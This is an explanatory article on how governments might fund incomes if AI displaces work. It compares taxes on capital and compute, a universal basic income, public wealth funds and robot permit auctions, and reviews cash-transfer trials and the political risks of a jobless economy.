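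At the tax rates used in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), the federal government would lose about $109 billion a year for every $1 trillion of income that moved from highly paid work to capital. The paper puts the average federal tax rate of the richest fifth of households at 25.9%. It assumes that half of the extra capital income from AI comes from new investments taxed at about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits taxed at about 28%. That averages 19%, which the paper lowers to 15% to allow for evasion.

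Total revenue could still rise because the economy would be growing. In the most extreme of the four scenarios, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. After 30 years, federal debt is lower than it would have been without AI by 49% of GDP, or by 94% of GDP if well-paid workers share the extra income. But that scenario removes only 6% of workers from the workforce. If most people lost their jobs, revenue from wage taxes would fall much further, just as more people needed support.

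### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or a work requirement. Paying $25,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion. That is more than a quarter of American GDP in 2025, which was about $31 trillion, and more than one and a half times federal revenue in that fiscal year, which was about $5.2 trillion. Spending on health care, defence and other programmes would be additional.

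Growth would make the same payment much easier to afford.

| Size of the economy | GDP | Cost as a share of GDP | Cost as a share of the added output |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2025 | $31 trillion | 27% | – |
| After one doubling | $62 trillion | 14% | 27% |
| After three doublings | $248 trillion | 3.4% | 3.9% |

If federal revenue stayed at its current 17% of GDP, the payment would take about a fifth of that revenue after GDP had doubled three times. Three doublings would take 84 years at the 2.5% annual growth that most economists expect, 15 years at 15% growth, and three years if GDP doubled every year.

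A fixed payment would also fall further behind as the economy grew. At present, $25,000 is 27% of output per person, but after output per person doubled three times, it would be 3.4%. If the government raised the payment in line with output per person, it would always cost 27% of GDP.

While most people have jobs, the gross cost of the payments overstates the burden, because many recipients would return much of the money in higher taxes. If most jobs disappeared, fewer people could do that.

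Replacing existing benefits would save some money but could hurt the people who depend on them. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that a UBI would send a much larger share of spending to middle-income households, and to childless adults who are neither old nor disabled, than existing benefits do. Poorer people would lose out unless total spending rose sharply. Even paying each person $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion annually.

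### Taxing capital and compute

Governments could replace lost revenue from wage taxes by taxing capital more heavily. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed higher taxes on capital gains and lower taxes on wages (Fortune, 2026). Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by about 15%. That would give companies less reason to replace people. But those taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare, which voters regard as benefits they have earned.

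Congress could raise existing taxes on profits and high incomes. It could also end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited an asset. But higher taxes discourage investment, and because capital can move abroad, one country acting alone would raise less than many acting together. Amodei has argued that billionaires should support a well-designed progressive tax, because otherwise they will get one "designed by a mob".

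Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood expect governments to rely more on taxing consumption as capital's share of income approaches 100%. A consumption tax can reach existing fortunes when their owners spend them. But while AI and robots earn very high returns, their owners have a strong incentive to reinvest instead of spending, so the tax might raise little during the years when people are losing their jobs.

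Governments could also tax compute, by charging for chips, for calculations or for the text that models produce. Large data centres are hard to hide, and officials wouldn't have to work out how much profit came from AI. But a tax on calculations would charge a company the same amount per calculation whether its AI was designing a valuable drug or writing junk mail. If better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a task by 90%, the tax on that task would also fall by 90%, and revenue would fall unless people used ten times as much AI. Some supporters want such a tax mainly to slow AI down, and the best rate for that probably wouldn't raise the most money.

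### Owning a share of the machines

A public wealth fund owns shares or other assets on behalf of citizens. The best-known American example, in Alaska, invests part of the state's oil income and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. OpenAI's April proposals included taxes on robots, safety nets that expand automatically, and a national fund that would pay people directly from AI-driven growth, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

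Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he values the resulting fund at $7 trillion and expects it to earn a 5% dividend, enough to pay every American about $1,000 a year. The fund would need $170 trillion, 24 times as much, to pay every American $25,000 a year at the same rate. Even a 5% dividend is a lot to expect from companies that are still spending heavily to grow.

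The idea has support on the right too. Saunders writes in *AIPolitics 20* that President Trump told reporters he was exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that the government could give parts of them to the public. According to Webull, OpenAI had reportedly offered the administration 5% of the company. For a 5% stake to be worth $1,000 per American, a company would have to be worth at least $6.8 trillion, and that would be a single payment.

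Dynan and colleagues see several advantages in public ownership of shares over taxing profits. Congress can change a tax rate with a narrow majority, but it would face more legal and political obstacles to giving up shares. People may also regard dividends as income they own, not as redistribution. And companies work hard to avoid taxes so that they can pay their shareholders more, but those shareholders would now include the public.

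The government would still have to get the shares. If it borrowed to buy them, taxpayers would be betting with borrowed money. If it took them from AI companies as a tax, it would need to decide which companies qualify. It would also have to act early, because investors raise share prices as soon as they expect large profits. Much of the gain may come before a company goes public. Privately held firms accounted for 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% recently, according to figures that Dynan and colleagues cite.

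The gains could go into an account for each person instead of one fund. Anthropic has proposed accounts that hold AI shares for children, young adults and workers whose jobs are at risk, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. People could withdraw money while changing careers. If they could sell their shares freely, though, some would sell early and have nothing when wages fell. A simulation by Ye and Benzell (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, also suggests that giving everyone capital would help low-skilled workers at first but lower growth in the long run.

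Alaska also shows that politicians can reduce a dividend without touching the fund. In 2016 the governor halved the payment to help close a budget gap, and since then the state has often paid less than its old formula required.

### Selling permits for AI and robots

In Plan A, as Buteau summarises it, governments instead limit the number of robots and the amount of compute, auction permits to use them, and pay most of the proceeds to citizens. These payments are a citizens' dividend, which goes to every citizen and rises and falls with the returns on an asset or permit.

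The limit makes the permits valuable. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to run and does work worth $250,000. Without a limit, companies would keep adding robots until competition drove the value of that work down towards the cost of running the robot. If the government stopped them while the work was still worth $250,000, a company would pay up to $200,000 a year for a permit to run one more.

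The scenario uses a permit price of about $200,000 and allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032. Selling all 80 million permits in one year would raise $16 trillion, or about $59,000 for each of some 270 million adults. That would cover the scenario's first dividend of $45,000 without any income from compute. But $16 trillion is half of current American GDP, and raising it depends on robots that nobody has built yet.

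According to Windfall Trust, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that permits for data centres alone could pay for a larger welfare state. The revenue would also depend on an international agreement. If that agreement collapsed and companies could add robots freely, permits would lose their value, and people might lose their income in the same month.

A dividend would give voters a reason to defend the limit on robots, but not necessarily to keep it at the safest level. If allowing twice as many robots reduced the permit price by only a quarter, revenue would rise by half, and voters could want a looser limit just for the larger dividend.

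The table compares the ways of raising the money.

| Method | Who pays | When the money arrives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI from general taxes | Mostly workers at first | As soon as a government can tax or borrow | Revenue shrinks as jobs disappear |
| Capital or compute tax | Owners and users of AI | Once profits or AI use are large | Companies and data centres move abroad |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Slowly, unless the fund starts large | Shares lose value or politicians divert the income |
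| Permit auctions | Companies that use AI and robots | Once the limits make permits scarce | Revenue disappears if the limits do |

### From $25,000 to $1.6 million

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a dividend that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. But Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan lets the economy no more than double each year. Under that limit, a dividend that took a constant share of output could reach only $100,000 by 2035.

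Alexander gives two reasons for the rise. The dividend is pegged to compute, so it increases as factories make more chips, and he adjusts the dollar amounts for the "extreme deflation" that occurs as machine-made goods become very cheap. At the growth rates Davidson took from the AI Futures Project, compute would grow fourfold to tenfold in those two years. The remaining factor of 6 to 16 would have to come from falling prices, higher permit fees or a larger share of output.

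A made-up household shows how falling prices can produce such figures. It receives $25,000 in both years and spends half on rent and half on machine-made goods. It stays in the same flat at the same rent, but the goods become 100 times cheaper. In the second year, it can buy goods that would have cost $1.25 million in the first, so at the old prices its total spending appears to have risen about 50-fold. An index that keeps giving rent and goods equal weight, which is closer to how statisticians measure real GDP, shows only a tenfold gain.

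Measuring the gain in compute or AI can exaggerate it even more. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, the same money buys 64 times as much AI after about 20 months. Somebody whose salary hasn't changed since early 2025 can buy roughly that much more AI today, but is not 64 times as rich.

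Paying $1.6 million to each of 270 million adults would cost $432 trillion, which confirms that the figure can't be an ordinary measure of income. If output could at most quadruple between 2033 and 2035, it would have to be at least $108 trillion in 2033 to reach that total. At that minimum, the dividend would rise from 6% of output in 2033 to 100% in 2035.

The scenario's own figures are easier to reconcile with its growth rates. Hamamoto, who checked them in October 2026, gives a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040, all in 2025 dollars. The dividend grows 22-fold in the first three years. Output would grow eightfold in that time if it doubled every year, so the dividend's share of it would have to nearly triple. After 2035 the dividend grows by an average of 58% a year, which output could match. The scenario describes its exact numbers as uncertain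 and expresses confidence only that AI will transform the economy enough for governments to build up enormous public funds.

None of these figures is a good measure of living standards by itself. It would be more useful to know whether someone living on the dividend could afford, for example, a home within an hour of a particular city or a week of care from a human nurse.

### What cash trials can show

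OpenResearch, a research group that Sam Altman helped fund, ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. For three years starting in 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported the first results in 2024. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, their labour-force participation was 2 percentage points lower, and they earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure and didn't move into better jobs.

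Early results from a smaller trial in Stockton, California, were more favourable. The city's programme paid 125 residents $500 a month for two years. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* reports that the results suggested lower unemployment, less debt and better emotional wellbeing.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays whole villages, so its trial can also detect effects on local prices and businesses. Adults in some villages receive about $22 a month for 12 years, and others received payments for two years or a single lump sum. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that people were not working less overall, although many had moved from paid labour to running their own small businesses.

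These trials are good evidence that modest payments don't make most people stop working. We can learn little from them about an economy without jobs, because the recipients could still find work and nearly everybody around the American recipients was still earning. The money also came from outside, so nobody had to tax the recipients' own economy to pay for it. The American payments were temporary and went to too few people to affect rents.

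If employers needed hardly anyone, it wouldn't matter much that a payment made people work slightly less. How people lived without work would matter more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Dynan and colleagues describe an experiment in a refugee camp in which having a job improved people's wellbeing more than money alone did. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

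But a German study found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from social norms, which could change if most people were out of work. For now, 67% of Americans in a survey of 12,000 said a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad. Asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% a universal basic income.

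Public jobs would let governments share work as well as money. Dynan and colleagues suggest paying people to care for children and the elderly, because many families can't afford care and some kinds of it need little training or equipment. They also suggest encouraging earlier retirement and shorter working weeks, which would free some of the remaining jobs for others.

### Land and other scarce goods

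Land in central London would stay scarce even if robots built the houses. When everything else gets cheaper, people have more money to bid for what remains scarce, and Hamamoto notes that land becomes more expensive in Plan A. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that everyone who wants a nice house could have one in a new building. He may be right, but many of those buildings would be where few people live now.

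Even if everyone received an equal dividend, people who also owned shares in AI companies could outbid those who had only the dividend for scarce goods. Landlords could also capture part of the dividend. If everyone in a crowded city received another $10,000 a year and nobody could build there, competition for the same flats would push up rents. Taxing the value of land could return some of that money to the public without reducing the supply of land, since owners can't move it or produce less of it.

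### Countries that own little AI

The United States could tax its own AI companies, but most countries have none of comparable size. A country that exports clothing or runs call centres could lose that income while the profits from automation went to American or Chinese firms. Its government could tax what its people bought, but not the data centres abroad that had replaced its workers. *The Missing Institution*, a proposal by Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, calls for a global dividend system that countries start planning before the losses arrive.

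Plan A includes a modest version of this. Webull reports that the American government pays about 4 billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 a year each. China is excluded because it has a similar boom. The payments cost $4.8 trillion a year, nearly as much as all American federal revenue today. Hamamoto puts the later payment at $9,000 a person, when Americans receive about $1 million. The ratio of an American's dividend to a foreigner's therefore rises from about 38 to 1 to more than 100 to 1. Plan A calls this "a concession to political reality" and doesn't claim that it is fair.

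The AI Futures Project expects the average person's real wealth to rise as much as world output in the 2030s, partly because of the dividend. But if the population hardly changes, output per person rises about as much as total output, however unequally people share it.

Poorer countries would also have little to bargain with. Alexander writes that giving them a share isn't strictly necessary for Plan A, because no country except the United States and China can do much with AI. Payments to poorer countries would then depend on the goodwill of American voters, who could end them at any election.

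### Political power without work

Workers have political power partly because other people need their work. They can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Epoch AI describes the argument that this power helped democracy and the welfare state grow after the Industrial Revolution, when cities and literacy also made it easier for workers to organise. If robots did all the work, a UBI would last only as long as the state could still make companies pay for it and chose to support people whose labour it no longer needed.

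Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger "the intelligence curse" in their 2025 essay series of that name. They compare it to the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to function. If AI gradually replaced people as workers, officials and soldiers, people could lose influence over all three without a coup or an AI rebellion.

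The main evidence that people could keep political rights without working is that rich democracies already spend large sums on people who don't work, including children, pensioners and many disabled people. Norway has also remained a democracy since it found oil. But it had strong institutions before then, and its government still needs workers. Most pensioners once worked too, and their working children have an interest in keeping pensions. These cases show that some people can keep political rights without working, but not that a whole population could.

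Owning capital might protect people better than receiving a payment. Epoch AI discusses combining universal ownership with "kill switches", which would let people turn off some of the machines, much as workers can now go on strike. The switches would give citizens leverage only if the government and the companies couldn't override them. Hackers or a small group of owners could also use them to threaten to shut down a hospital or a power station.

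### Time to pass laws

Governments can send out money quickly in an emergency. The United States authorised its first pandemic payments on 27 March 2020, and millions of people had the money by mid-April. But the government borrowed that money, and it already had most recipients' details from their tax returns. New institutions take longer. Congress created Social Security in August 1935, but regular monthly pensions didn't start until January 1940. Alaskans voted to create the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 and received their first dividend in 1982.

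A one- or two-year takeoff would end before a programme that slow had paid anybody. Alexander doubts that even a nimble, competent government could respond in that time. The government could still make emergency payments, but the extra output to fund them might not exist yet. If most of the acceleration happened inside a few AI companies, the government would face an $8.5 trillion bill with an economy about the size of today's.

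Congress could prepare by passing laws that take effect automatically under set economic conditions. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes an "AI Dividend" that would start after a sustained fall in labour-force participation, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity without matching job growth. Anthropic's proposals also depend on the job market. They would begin with capital accounts and wage insurance, expand unemployment insurance if unemployment reached about 10%, and move towards a basic income only if unemployment exceeded its historical peaks.

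Triggers based on unemployment could react too late. Windfall Trust points out that people who give up looking for work, or never start, don't count as unemployed, so hiring and labour-force participation may give an earlier warning. In a very fast takeoff, even those figures might barely move before superintelligence arrived. A trigger based on AI companies' revenue, or on how much of their research is led by AI, would respond sooner, but might start payments when few people had lost their jobs.

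A ten-year intermediate period would leave time to create a fund or a permit system, start with small payments and correct mistakes. In Plan A, the dividend begins three or four years after the United States and China reach their agreement. Congress would still have a reason to act early in that decade, while most voters still have jobs and pay taxes, and before the owners of AI gain most of the wealth and political influence they could use to block a law.
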